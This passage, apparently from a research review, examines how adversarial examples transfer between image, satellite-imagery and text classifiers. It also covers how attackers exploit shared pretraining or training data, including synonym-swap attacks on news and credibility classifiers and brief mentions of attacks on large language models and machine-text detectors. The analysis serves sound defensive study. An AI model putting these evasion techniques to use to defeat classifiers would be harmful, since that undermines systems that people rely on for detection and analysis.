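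The remaining surrogates also shared some training with the target. Half had the same pretraining, which was the most helpful factor under CW-EOT, and all were trained on the same real photographs. Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping a model and its data secret is not enough against attackers who can probe the target. Their results support that conclusion, but it doesn't cover an attacker who gets no outputs from the target.

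They also checked whether some kinds of detector made better surrogates in general. They compared transformers with convolutional networks, the two kinds of pretraining, and the combined training set with the single ones, and found no reliable advantage for any of them. But the confidence intervals were wide. For the combined training set under CW-EOT, the interval runs from about 15 points worse to 17 points better. Some kinds of detector could still be better surrogates in general, but an attacker who doesn't know the target can't use these results to choose one.

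### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

Zhang, Sang and colleagues, in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021), tested more directly whether fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the pretrained weights they start from. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of seven datasets in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning all the weights of a model pretrained on ImageNet, and by training only the last part of that pretrained model. They attacked each model with full access to it and a very small perturbation budget, apparently 0.5/255. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

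| Dataset | Trained from scratch | All weights fine-tuned | Only the last part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 34% | 83% | 96% |
| NICO (photographs of objects and animals) | 34% | 70% | 89% |
| Flowers | 9% | 70% | 91% |
| Cars | 28% | 77% | 100% |
| Food | 62% | 72% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Printed letters | 0% | 97% | 100% |

Pretraining usually made the models more accurate on ordinary images but much easier to attack. This is especially clear on CIFAR-10, where the model trained from scratch and the fully fine-tuned model were almost equally accurate before the attack, at 95.44% and 95.54%. The attack reduced the accuracy of the model trained from scratch to 57.33% and that of the fine-tuned model to 1.34%. With other attacks and budgets, the fine-tuned model did worse in 26 of 28 comparisons.

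These attacks had full access to the target, so they don't show transfer. To test transfer, Zhang, Sang and colleagues used the pretrained ImageNet model to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a model when added to almost any image. They then added it to images from the new tasks. It clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected those trained from scratch.

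This is good evidence of inheritance, because the two targets had the same design, learned from the same task images, and differed only in pretraining. But the attacker used the same pretrained file that the fine-tuned model started from, so this test doesn't separate the effects of shared weights and shared pretraining data either. Adding a second, separately pretrained ImageNet model would have helped.

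A test with the printed letters suggests that the weakness comes from the pretrained weights rather than the fine-tuning data. A universal perturbation computed for the finished fine-tuned model also worked very well on the same model at the start of fine-tuning, before it had learned much from the letters.

Accuracy also tended to fall more when the new dataset looked less like ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a model has to rely more on inherited non-robust features when the objects it learned to recognise help little with its new task. If so, pretraining on everyday photographs could make models for unusual kinds of image particularly vulnerable. However, the evidence is a correlation across seven datasets, and it concerns attacks with full access to the model. The average loss was somewhat smaller for larger pretrained networks, falling from 81% for a ResNet-18 to 69% for a network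 eleven times its size.

### Attacks built on a public backbone

If fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, an attacker may be able to prepare an alteration before the target exists. Ban and Dong (2022) tried this with universal perturbations in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*. They downloaded a pretrained model and used ImageNet pictures to compute a single pattern for it. They then added this pattern to images from ten other tasks, such as recognising cars, pets or house numbers, and tested models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

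They compared weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers change least, so they designed the pattern to produce abnormally strong responses in the first layer. These responses drown out the useful features in later layers, even though fine-tuning has changed those layers more. Sun and colleagues also attacked the first layer, but because their surrogate had too few images to learn the later layers.

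| Pretrained model | Best earlier method | Ban and Dong's method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.69% | 95.30% |

The figures are total error rates averaged over the ten tasks. They include images that the target got wrong without any attack, although Ban and Dong call them success rates. The budget was a generous 0.05. Ban and Dong also tested each pattern at four stages of its computation and reported the best result, which an attacker without the target's answers couldn't identify.

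The error rates behind these averages also varied widely by task, from 11.40% to 94.99% for the ResNet-101. The lowest rate includes mistakes the model would have made without the pattern, so the pattern must have done little damage on that task.

In one of their experiments, a model fine-tuned on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, reached about 97% accuracy on unaltered images but only 28.96% with the pattern added, so few of its errors on the altered images were ordinary mistakes. Earlier in fine-tuning, the model had scored 95.38% on unaltered images and 55.02% with the pattern. More fine-tuning made it slightly better at its task but much more vulnerable, so further training on private data doesn't necessarily remove an inherited weakness.

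An attacker who chose the pattern that best fooled the public pretrained model would have chosen one that worked less well on models fine-tuned from it. One older method fooled the pretrained ResNet-101 on 94.62% of ImageNet images, but averaged about 59% on the new tasks. The simplest version of Ban and Dong's method fooled the pretrained model on only 37.44% of ImageNet images, but averaged about 67% on the new tasks.

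*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues, is a broader comparison. They trained 352 models from 21 public backbones on four datasets of everyday objects, flowers and pets. The surrogate and target always started from the same backbone, but could differ in the dataset, the number of layers added at the end, and whether the developer fine-tuned all the weights or only the added layers. This gave about 20,000 comparisons.

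Attacks weakened most when the surrogate and target differed in how much of the network was fine-tuned. Differences in the dataset mattered less, and differences in the number of added layers mattered least. Targets with only their last layers trained were very easy to fool. Attacks from surrogates were much less effective against targets with all their weights fine-tuned, and knowing other training details hardly helped.

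Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the public backbone without training a surrogate for any task. They report that this worked better than almost all of the surrogates and nearly as well as an attack with full access to the target. If so, an attacker who knows which pretrained weights the target uses may not need the fine-tuning data.

That result warrants caution because the paper presents its main results in charts and doesn't state the perturbation budget. Its error rates also include images the target got wrong before the attack. For several backbones pretrained by colouring black-and-white pictures, the average rates are 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so these rates may reflect models that had learned almost nothing rather than successful attacks.

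The comparison with attacks that query the target also favors the backbone attack. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the rival method only 10 queries per image, though they report a range of 1,000 to 100,000 in their review of earlier work. Beating a method limited to so few queries doesn't show that a public backbone is more useful to an attacker than being able to query the target.

The paper's most striking claim is that knowing the backbone's weights is at least as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the developers trained the target. The paper tests this with two sets of models that differed only in batch size, the number of images the training algorithm processes at a time. One set served as surrogates for the other, to represent an attacker who knows everything except the weights. But as the paper describes it, both sets started from the same pretrained backbone,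 so that attacker also had the target's starting weights and lacked only the changes made by fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a surrogate for the task may add little for an attacker who already has the backbone, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do without the backbone.

Researchers have kept studying attackers who have the public pretrained weights a target was built from but don't know its task. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) assumes that the attacker knows neither the pretraining data nor the final model's task. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) extends the problem to vision transformers, including ones whose developers fine-tune only a small share of the weights. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, counting an attack as successful only if the target outputs the label the attacker chose.

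This attacker is the reverse of one who knows only the training data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes a typical defender as controlling the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, and possibly not knowing what data went into the downloaded model. An intelligence service could afford to pretrain its own model, and then no outsider would have its starting weights. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, CW-EOT succeeded 27% to 33% of the time between detectors with the same kind of pretraining, but only 6% to 12% between detectors with different kinds. The lower rates are closer to what an outsider could expect against a privately pretrained model, unless the service pretrained it on the same public images as everyone else.

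## Satellite and aerial imagery

Some models for overhead images give the whole image one label, such as "harbour". Others recognise types of ship or aircraft, or compare two images of the same place to find what has changed. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* that developers commonly start from networks pretrained on everyday photographs, because labelled overhead images are scarce and training a large network from scratch is expensive. An outsider's surrogate might therefore share overhead training images, pretrained weights, or both with a target.

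### Public datasets with defence and intelligence sponsors

US defence and intelligence bodies have helped to create several public collections of labelled overhead images.

| Dataset | Sponsors | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| xView | The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office for commercial technology, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images | Objects such as vehicles, ships and buildings |
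| SpaceNet | CosmiQ Works, a laboratory of the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel, with several private companies | Outlines of buildings, and roads |
| Functional Map of the World | IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community | What a building or site is used for, such as an airport or a hospital |

An outsider who wants to imitate an American system would probably try these collections first, but agency sponsorship doesn't mean that any working model was trained on them. An agency can fund a public dataset to interest university researchers in a problem, then train its own models on secret images and labels. Intelligence services rarely disclose what they train their working models on, so a claim that a particular system used xView, for example, needs separate evidence.

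An attacker who guesses the wrong dataset could still guess the right image source, because all three collections at first used images from satellites run by one company, DigitalGlobe. A service that bought images from DigitalGlobe would have data from the same source even if it never used the public collections, but a service with its own satellites might not.

The transfer experiments below used academic collections rather than any of these three datasets, so they show how attacks transfer between models for overhead images in general.

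### Identical training images, little transfer

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) attacks six models that compare two aligned pictures of the same place. Each model marks the pixels where the land cover changed and names the cover before and after, such as farmland and then buildings. Two models are convolutional networks, two are transformers, and two use Mamba, a newer design for finding patterns across a large image. The four test datasets range from city images at 10 centimetres per pixel to dryland images at 30 metres per pixel.

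The measure of success was the relative fall in the model's F-score, so a drop from 70 to 7 is a 90% loss. The F-score is high only if the model finds most of the real changes and raises few false alarms. A changed pixel counts as correct only if the model both notices the change and names the land cover correctly. The relative fall differs from the attack success rate because it is based on the quality of a whole map, not a count of images.

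Yu and colleagues allowed a change of 2/255 to each of the two pictures, a quarter of the common budget. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that repeats a small gradient step and trims the result to stay within the budget. With full access to the target model, PGD cut the score by an average of 88.11%. When they made the alterations using one model and tested them on another, the average cut was 4.43%.

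The next table splits that average by how closely the two models are related. The averages for each group of model pairs are calculated from the published results. "Encoder" here means the backbone.

| Test | Number of ordered pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target | | 88.1% |
| BGSNet and CPGNet, which have the same encoder | 2 | 19.7% |
| ChangeMamba and FoBa, whose encoders are two sizes of one design | 2 | 10.9% |
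| All other pairs | 26 | 2.8% |
| Random shift of the pictures by up to one pixel, with no attack | | 2.1% |

For most pairs, a transferred attack did hardly more damage than randomly shifting the images by a pixel. On the dryland images, the shift lowered the models' scores by 5.9% on average, while transferred attacks lowered them by only 2.9%.

The surrogate and target almost certainly learned from the same images and labels, although the paper doesn't say so outright. It reports transfer results separately for each dataset, and the datasets have different lists of land-cover classes, so a model trained on one couldn't give the answers that another requires. An outsider could hardly know more about the target's training data, yet the attacks nearly always failed. This is the strongest case so far against the idea that shared training data are enough for attacks to transfer.

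The largest losses in score were 26.59%, for attacks made on CPGNet and tested on BGSNet, and 12.76% in the opposite direction. Both models use the same vision transformer as their encoder. The 26.59% is an average of results that ranged from 8% on the drylands to 53% on one of the two city datasets. The paper does not appear to say whether the two encoders also started from the same pretrained file, so the losses could be due to the shared design, shared weights, or both. Belonging to the same broad family was not enough for attacks to transfer well, since attacks between the two convolutional networks lowered the target's score by only about 1% or less.

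The small budget probably explains part of the failure. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Crawford and colleagues, many of the alterations that succeeded at such small budgets exploited quirks of a single model. Weak transfer at 2/255 is therefore expected, and it doesn't mean that overhead images are unusually safe.

Yu and colleagues also warn that their result does not establish security against attackers without access. They didn't try attacks designed to transfer, better surrogates or queries to the target. They trained each model only once, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary between training runs.

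The 88% overstates how well even the attacks with full access hid changes. The models' score for locating change of any type fell by only 23% to 32%. On three of the four datasets, the models gave the wrong description to at least 95% of the changed pixels they still detected. An analyst who uses such a model only to decide where to look would therefore be affected much less than one who relies on its description of what was built or cleared. When the attack targeted the location of change instead, the location score fell by 70% to 86%, so an attacker with full access can also severely weaken the models' ability to find change.

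### Stronger attacks on the same data

Two of the same researchers, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), had earlier reported much more successful transfer with Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack, which mix several images together while computing an alteration. According to Yu and colleagues, these alterations transfer between scene classifiers and between models that label every pixel. Xu and Ghamisi called them "universal" because they work on many models, not because one pattern works on many images.

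Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested both methods against a new one of their own in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*. They used two collections of images taken mainly from Google Earth: 7,776 pictures of ships in 42 classes, including aircraft carriers and destroyers, and 9,589 pictures of 20 types of aircraft. They trained six convolutional networks on the same four fifths of each collection, then attacked pictures from the remaining fifth that all six labelled correctly. The budget was 16/255, eight times that of Yu and colleagues.

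The new method tries to stop an alteration from depending on how one surrogate responds to one exact picture. It blends small regions of other pictures into the image, repeats this many times and averages the gradients. Earlier methods mixed whole pictures or pasted pieces together, which can destroy the content the model should recognise. The new method also discourages fine-grained noise, because networks vary in how they respond to it.

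Its last component changes the loss. An ordinary attack tries to lower the probability of the correct label, which the model computes from all its scores. When one score is far above the rest, a small change in the scores barely changes that probability, so the gradient almost vanishes. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by lowering the correct label's score directly.

The table gives attack success rates for four of the pairs tested on ships.

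| Surrogate | Target | PGD | Mixcut-Attack | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 18.23% | 79.01% | 97.83% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception-ResNet-V2 | 32.47% | 55.95% | 68.44% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 29.05% | 44.46% | 69.19% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | VGG-19 | 3.49% | 9.65% | 24.31% |

The training data were the same throughout, so they can't explain the differences in the table. In the top row, changing only the attack raised success from 18% to 98%. A poor result from PGD, such as the one in the change-detection experiment, is therefore weak evidence about the most that an attacker could achieve with the same data. But Liu and colleagues tested only a large budget, and neither experiment shows whether a stronger attack would often succeed at 2/255.

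Even with identical data and the strongest attack, success between these pairs ranged from 24% to 98%, depending on the architectures. It also depended on which model was the surrogate. When Liu and colleagues ran PGD on VGG-16, it misled ResNet-34 about 76% of the time, compared with 18% the other way round. This difference probably comes from how smooth the surrogate is or how sensitive the target is. Gradient alignment can't explain it, because the angle between two models' gradients at a given image is the same whichever model is the surrogate.

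The new method had similar results on aircraft, where attacks built on ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 94.38% of the time. The comparison with older methods is less reliable for aircraft, because Liu and colleagues took the older methods' figures from an earlier paper. In that paper, PGD fooled ResNet-34 only 75.8% of the time, even with full access to the model. PGD succeeded every time on ships, which suggests that the earlier paper used a weak version of it.

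An attacker who can't see the target's outputs would also struggle to tune the new method. On aircraft, penalising fine-grained noise more heavily raised success against Inception-ResNet-V2 from 47% to 75%, but beyond a certain point it weakened attacks on the other targets. Liu and colleagues could choose a compromise because they had measured success against every target.

Since the surrogate and target always had the same training set, these experiments can't show how well an attacker would do with different pictures of ships. One could test this by training the surrogate on one satellite archive and the target on another, while keeping the architecture and attack fixed. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

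### Patterns made without satellite images

Bai and colleagues gave their attacker only 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a public network pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker had no overhead images and didn't know what task the target performed. The researchers used the photographs and the network to compute a single pattern that drives some of the network's features to abnormally high values. They then added the pattern to aerial pictures and tested models that label land use on them.

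The method resembles the attack by Ban and Dong, who overloaded a pretrained network's first layer. Bai and colleagues target individual neurons, each of which produces one number in the network's list of features. The simpler version of their attack picks one neuron at random. The stronger version picks a group of neurons whose values depend closely on each other, on the theory that these carry more of the information a classifier uses.

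Each target was trained on one of two public image collections, UCM or AID. UCM contains 100 pictures in each of 21 land-use classes, and AID contains 10,000 pictures in 30 classes. For the four main targets, the researchers trained only the last layers of pretrained networks. The table gives the accuracy of six targets before and after the researchers added patterns to the images. They computed the patterns on a pretrained ResNet-18, with a budget of 16/255.

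| Target | UCM, before | UCM, after | AID, before | AID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from the same weights | 93.24% | 11.49% | 89.66% | 5.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.48% | 38.95% | 90.44% | 19.95% |
| VGG-11 | 90.76% | 37.61% | 89.80% | 19.50% |
| VGG-19 | 91.33% | 65.67% | 87.40% | 47.40% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.29% | 41.42% | 84.98% | 21.20% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 93.81% | 58.91% | 88.92% | 36.62% |

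The target in the first row is almost the same network as the surrogate, so we can learn little about training data from its drop to near-chance accuracy. The targets in the other rows have different architectures, so they can't share weights with the surrogate, and the attacker had none of their aerial pictures, but they still lost between 26 and 70 percentage points of accuracy.

Bai and colleagues describe these targets as sharing no architectural or training similarities with the surrogate, but the ResNet and VGG targets all started from ImageNet pretraining, and the other two probably did too. The shared ImageNet pictures could explain some of the transfer. This would agree with the deepfake experiment by Mamede and colleagues, where sharing pretraining helped one attack even between different backbones. The paper does not include a target pretrained on other images or trained from scratch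 on aerial pictures, which would have tested this explanation.

The paper's introduction gives average drops against unseen models of 48 points on UCM and 60 on AID, but these figures appear to rest on averages in its table of results across architectures that don't match the individual results. Averaging the individual results for the stronger method gives drops of 39 and 54 points. For targets that started from the surrogate's own weights, the corresponding drops are 75 and 80 points.

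At 16/255, a strong pattern over the whole picture might confuse a classifier without exploiting anything it shares with the surrogate, which could explain some of the remaining effect. The researchers report no test with a random pattern of the same strength. They also seem to have chosen the number of neurons, and how strongly to activate them, by watching the accuracy of fine-tuned models. An attacker who couldn't see the target's outputs would have to tune these settings on their own models and hope the same settings worked on the target. The researchers did average over ten patterns for each surrogate, so the figures aren't inflated by selecting the best pattern.

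Arakelyan and colleagues found that freezing most of the network also makes the target easier to attack. A service with enough labelled images could fine-tune all the weights instead.

### Pixels and objects on the ground

Every result so far assumes that the attacker can edit the image file, but people photographed by a satellite usually can't. They control the objects on the ground, and anything between those objects and the model can weaken or erase a carefully computed alteration.

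An attack on an image file can change every pixel, but to do the same physically, someone would have to alter the whole scene. A picture in the dryland dataset is 416 pixels wide and high at 30 metres per pixel, so it covers about 156 square kilometres. Even a picture of cropland in the sharper 75-centimetre dataset, at 256 pixels wide and high, covers nearly four hectares.

The alteration would also have to be implausibly precise. A budget of 2/255 is less than 1% of the brightness scale, and wet ground, a low sun or thin haze can easily change a surface's brightness by more than that. A satellite also can't record detail finer than its pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long spans about 15 pixels. At 30 metres per pixel, it fills only a small part of one, so any pattern on its roof is averaged with the car's surroundings.

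A satellite may photograph the same roof from different angles and in different seasons, so the roof can appear stretched, shaded, covered in snow or partly hidden by trees. Before the image reaches a model, the operator may also correct it for terrain and haze, resample it to a new grid, compress it and cut it into tiles. An outsider can't know exactly where the pixel or tile edges will fall.

The amount of protection this processing gives is uncertain. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, ordinary adversarial examples usually still worked after small random crops, rotations and colour changes. The tests used tiny photographs and mild edits, but they show that a shifted grid doesn't necessarily undo an attack. Getting the alteration into the scene is probably the bigger obstacle.

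Attackers face another limit with models that compare pictures from two dates, because they cannot change what a satellite photographed last year. Yu and colleagues found that altering only the later picture cut the models' scores by 53% to 70%, compared with 85% to 90% when both were altered. The models' descriptions of the earlier date also got worse, even though that picture was unaltered. These attacks were digital and had full access to the target model, so an outsider working on the ground could expect a far smaller effect.

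In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) generate a fog pattern, blend it into an image and adjust it until a model's output is wrong. They argue that broad, smooth shapes transfer between models better than fine noise because different architectures respond to similar large structures, and that these shapes also survive compression and filtering better. They report a transfer rate of up to 83.74% on NWPU, a public dataset of overhead scenes.

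That rate is hard to compare with the others because fog isn't limited to the usual perturbation budget. Suppose an image is mixed from one part fog and four parts original picture. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1, under fog with a brightness of 0.9, becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. That is a change of 0.16, or about 41/255, which is five times the common budget. Unoptimised fog of the same density would also cause some errors, so only errors beyond those would be evidence of an attack.

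The fog paper's abstract doesn't specify what the surrogate and target had in common, and the 83.74% alone doesn't show how much came from shared data. The researchers added the fog to image files in software, so this isn't a physical attack, despite the paper's title. No one can make real fog settle over an airfield in a computed shape.

Zhuang and colleagues credit Czaja and colleagues (2018) with drawing early attention to the particular difficulties that viewing angle, atmosphere and changes over time pose for attacks on satellite images. According to Bai and colleagues, the 2018 work simulated physical attacks on a computer, using each image's metadata to fit the alteration to the scene. Such a simulation is more realistic than letting the attacker change every pixel freely, but it can include only the effects its designers thought of.

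Other researchers have designed attacks that someone could carry out physically. Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) studied them against a detector of objects in aerial images, and Hao, Dang and Li (2025) against models that detect changes to buildings. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 study as limited to one kind of object and to visible patches in the later image. They cite it as evidence that altering the image from one date can disrupt the comparison.

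A physical attacker can use paint, tarpaulins and decoys to change a small area by any amount, whereas the digital experiments use a perturbation budget that keeps changes hard for people to see. Success rates at 8/255 therefore measure a different kind of attack and are not a strict upper limit on what someone could do on the ground. Yu, Liu, Bai and Zhuang report no transfer rates for physical objects photographed by a satellite.

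## News text and open-source reporting

A state newspaper has more control over its articles than a government has over satellite images of its territory, because the newspaper chooses every word and nothing like haze or a shifted pixel grid distorts the text. An intelligence service may translate the article before classifying it, though, which would replace many of those words. The experiments below don't test the effect of translation.

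Analysts who work from public reporting can use topic classifiers to sort articles by subject, sentiment classifiers to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and credibility classifiers to flag propaganda, rumours and false claims. They can also use event coders, which turn a report into a record of who did what to whom. For example, "Border guards detained four fishermen on Tuesday" becomes an arrest with a date and two parties. The attacks described here target all three kinds of classifier but not event coders.

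### Changing words instead of pixels

A writer can change "ship" to "vessel" or "boat", but not to anything in between, so following the surrogate's gradient usually leads to a point with no corresponding word. Most attackers therefore search by trying synonyms for the words that matter most to the surrogate's answer and keeping the swaps that bring the surrogate closest to an error. The usual limit is on the share of words changed. A 15% limit allows 6 changes in a 40-word news item.

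The synonyms that these attacks substitute often don't fit the context. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) prints altered news items that fooled all 63 of its classifiers. In one, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush", and in another, the company Nortel Networks became "Nortel Web".

Edits change the meaning of a text often enough to distort success rates. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams tried to fool credibility classifiers with small edits. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains human judgments of 680 altered texts. By majority vote, 318 kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. More than half therefore failed the basic requirement of preserving meaning, which an automatic count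 of wrong labels would miss.

Other attacks add words to a text without changing the original ones. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) put the same short phrase in front of every text, using a text generator to make it resemble ordinary English. Human raters judged these texts natural 44% of the time, compared with 83% for unaltered ones. An analyst might well notice such a phrase, unless the classifier has already sent the article somewhere no analyst will read it.

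### Where public text enters

A surrogate and a target can share labelled articles, unlabelled pretraining text, or both. AG News, a common public collection, has 120,000 short training items labelled as world news, sport, business, or science and technology. Developers who train a classifier on such a collection often start from word embeddings or a language model that someone else trained on unlabelled text. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists.

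BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its successor RoBERTa also learned from millions of news articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Large language models usually learn from much larger web collections, and many developers don't publish the exact mixture. Two classifiers may therefore share much of their pretraining text even if their developers used different labelled articles.

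### The same articles, different models

Yuan and colleagues kept the labelled training data fixed and varied the models. They trained their classifiers on AG News and, separately, on MR, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The models differed in four respects:

- tokenization, or whether the model splits text into words, pieces of words or single characters
- architecture
- word embeddings, which were either random at the start or pretrained
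- number of layers

For each target, the researchers first measured the transfer rate from a second copy with the same settings but different random starting weights. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between that rate and the rate when the surrogate differed in one respect. The greedy attack replaces words in order of importance, and the genetic attack keeps many altered versions and combines the best.

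| What differed | AG News, greedy | AG News, genetic | MR, greedy | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenization mattered most in every column. An attacker who knows the target's training articles but wrongly guesses how it splits words could therefore lose much of a greedy attack's effect. The small gaps for the genetic attack are harder to interpret, because its examples could have transferred either well or badly to every model.

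Attacks didn't always transfer between models trained on identical data. With the greedy attack on AG News, only 44.8% of the examples that fooled one LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence) also fooled another. This rate excludes altered texts that failed to fool the first LSTM, so it isn't an ordinary attack success rate. Only 19.0% of the examples that fooled an LSTM also fooled models in the BERT family. Attacks between members of that family transferred 39.6% of the time.

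Yuan and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes text classifiers more robust to transferred attacks. Their evidence is good for the BERT family, but those models also differ from the others in architecture and tokenization. Pretrained word embeddings alone made little difference. Targets that started with them misclassified 38% to 41% of transferred examples on average, compared with 41.5% for targets that started with random embeddings. In the image experiments, fine-tuned models inherited weaknesses from pretraining, but the attackers had either the target itself or the pretrained weights it started from, so those results don't contradict Yuan and colleagues' conclusion.

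### Word counts without a surrogate

Yuan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no surrogate at all. The attacker counts how often each word appears under each label in the training set, then computes

association = P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label))

Suppose four topics are equally common in the training articles, and "firm" appears in 200 articles, 140 of them about business. Business articles make up 70% of the articles containing "firm" but only 25% of all articles, so the word's association with business is 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. If "outfit" also appears in 200 articles, but only 40 are about business, its association is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. Replacing "firm" with "outfit" barely changes the meaning but removes a sign of business news. This makes "firm" a non-robust feature that anyone with the training data can find by counting.

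The next table compares attack success rates for swaps chosen from these counts and swaps chosen using six surrogates. Both methods could change up to 30% of the words.

| Target | AG News, word counts | AG News, surrogates | MR, word counts | MR, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 39.6% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.1% | 58.3% |

The word-count attack is unusually direct evidence about training data, because it uses no model whose architecture or weights could resemble the target's. It succeeded nine tenths as often as the surrogate models on film reviews and nearly three fifths as often on news. However, the comparison doesn't include random synonym swaps. Replacing 30% of the words with random synonyms would also cause some errors, so part of the 39.6% success rate may be unrelated to the training data.

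The attacker also had the exact training set, which may matter a great deal. Several of the swaps that Yuan and colleagues list for film reviews replace a word found under only one label with a word found only under the other. Some are everyday words with no obvious connection to film quality, so they probably appear in just a few reviews, and another sample from the same source could easily reverse the pattern. Word counts may have worked so well on MR because it has only about 10,700 texts. This fits the finding by Richards and colleagues that shared examples mattered more on image datasets with few pictures per class.

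Yuan and colleagues chose the six surrogates by measuring how well attacks transferred within a pool that included the targets, an advantage an outsider would lack. But when they repeated the process on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the resulting swaps fooled three models outside the pool 68% to 74% of the time.

### Changing the training data

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, separates transfer across architectures from transfer across training data, and describes a drastic loss of performance in transferred text attacks. Song and colleagues first changed the architecture while keeping the same training data, the SST collection of film-review sentences. They then kept an LSTM architecture and trained one model on SST and the other on longer reviews from the film site IMDB. The table gives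 the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Surrogate and target | Held fixed | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to BERT | SST training data | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT to LSTM | SST training data | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| SST to IMDB | LSTM architecture | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| IMDB to SST | LSTM architecture | 33.67 | 30.05 |

The average drop was 33 points when the architecture changed and 28 when the data changed. Individual results ranged from 14 to 51, so a difference of five points means little. The attacker didn't need the target's training texts in this test, but both collections contain English film reviews with the same two labels, so the test doesn't show that any text would work.

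Some of the effect may come from the meaning of the added phrases. Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words, but one phrase they added to positive reviews mentions an accident. A classifier could reasonably be expected to associate that with negative sentiment, whatever data it was trained on.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports a newer comparison, using detectors of machine-written text. With the surrogate's architecture fixed, the attack succeeded 96.58% of the time when the surrogate was trained on the target's dataset and 95.72% when it was trained on a different one. But the attack also queried the target more than 60 times per text. The target's answers could have made up for the different training data, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who cannot query the target.

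### Making labels for unlabelled text

An outsider may have many of a newspaper's articles but not the labels a service's analysts gave them. VDBA, an attack published in May 2025, assumes the attacker has only texts of the kind the target model handles. The attacker builds a labelled "shadow" dataset using public pretrained models and a clustering algorithm, which groups similar texts. They then train several surrogate models on this dataset and never query the target.

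VDBA's highest reported success rate against large language models, including Qwen2 and members of the GPT family, is 45.99%. It also has a reported improvement of 52.08% on two datasets, Emotion and SST5, but the abstract doesn't give the baseline or specify whether the gain is in percentage points, so the figure can't be converted into a success rate. SST5 rates film-review sentences on a five-step scale, so an error there can be as slight as "positive" instead of "very positive".

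The attack also does not isolate the effect of shared data. Its labels depend partly on public pretrained models, and a target may have started from the same models or from others trained on much the same text.

### Classifiers of credibility

Many tests of misinformation classifiers let the attacker see the target's answers. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), Fazla, Krauter and colleagues report success above 99%, but their attack works directly on the target. This setup might suit someone posting on social media, who can see which of their posts a platform removes. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) cites estimates that platforms allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. A newspaper, however, gets no comparable feedback from a foreign intelligence service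 that reads its articles.

The 2024 competition came closer to a transfer test. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), one team's entry, explains that the team built its attacks around two of the three target classifiers because those two were available from the start. But the organisers also provided the third, so it wasn't strictly an unseen target.

Attackers can also rewrite a whole article. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), a language model rewrote false stories in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The attacker needs no surrogate or knowledge of a particular training set, only a guess that the detector associates sober prose with truth. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies similar tests to three language models from different developers. If all three fail, that wouldn't prove they were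 trained on the same articles, because the cause could be a link between style and reliability that exists across news in general.

### Large language models as targets

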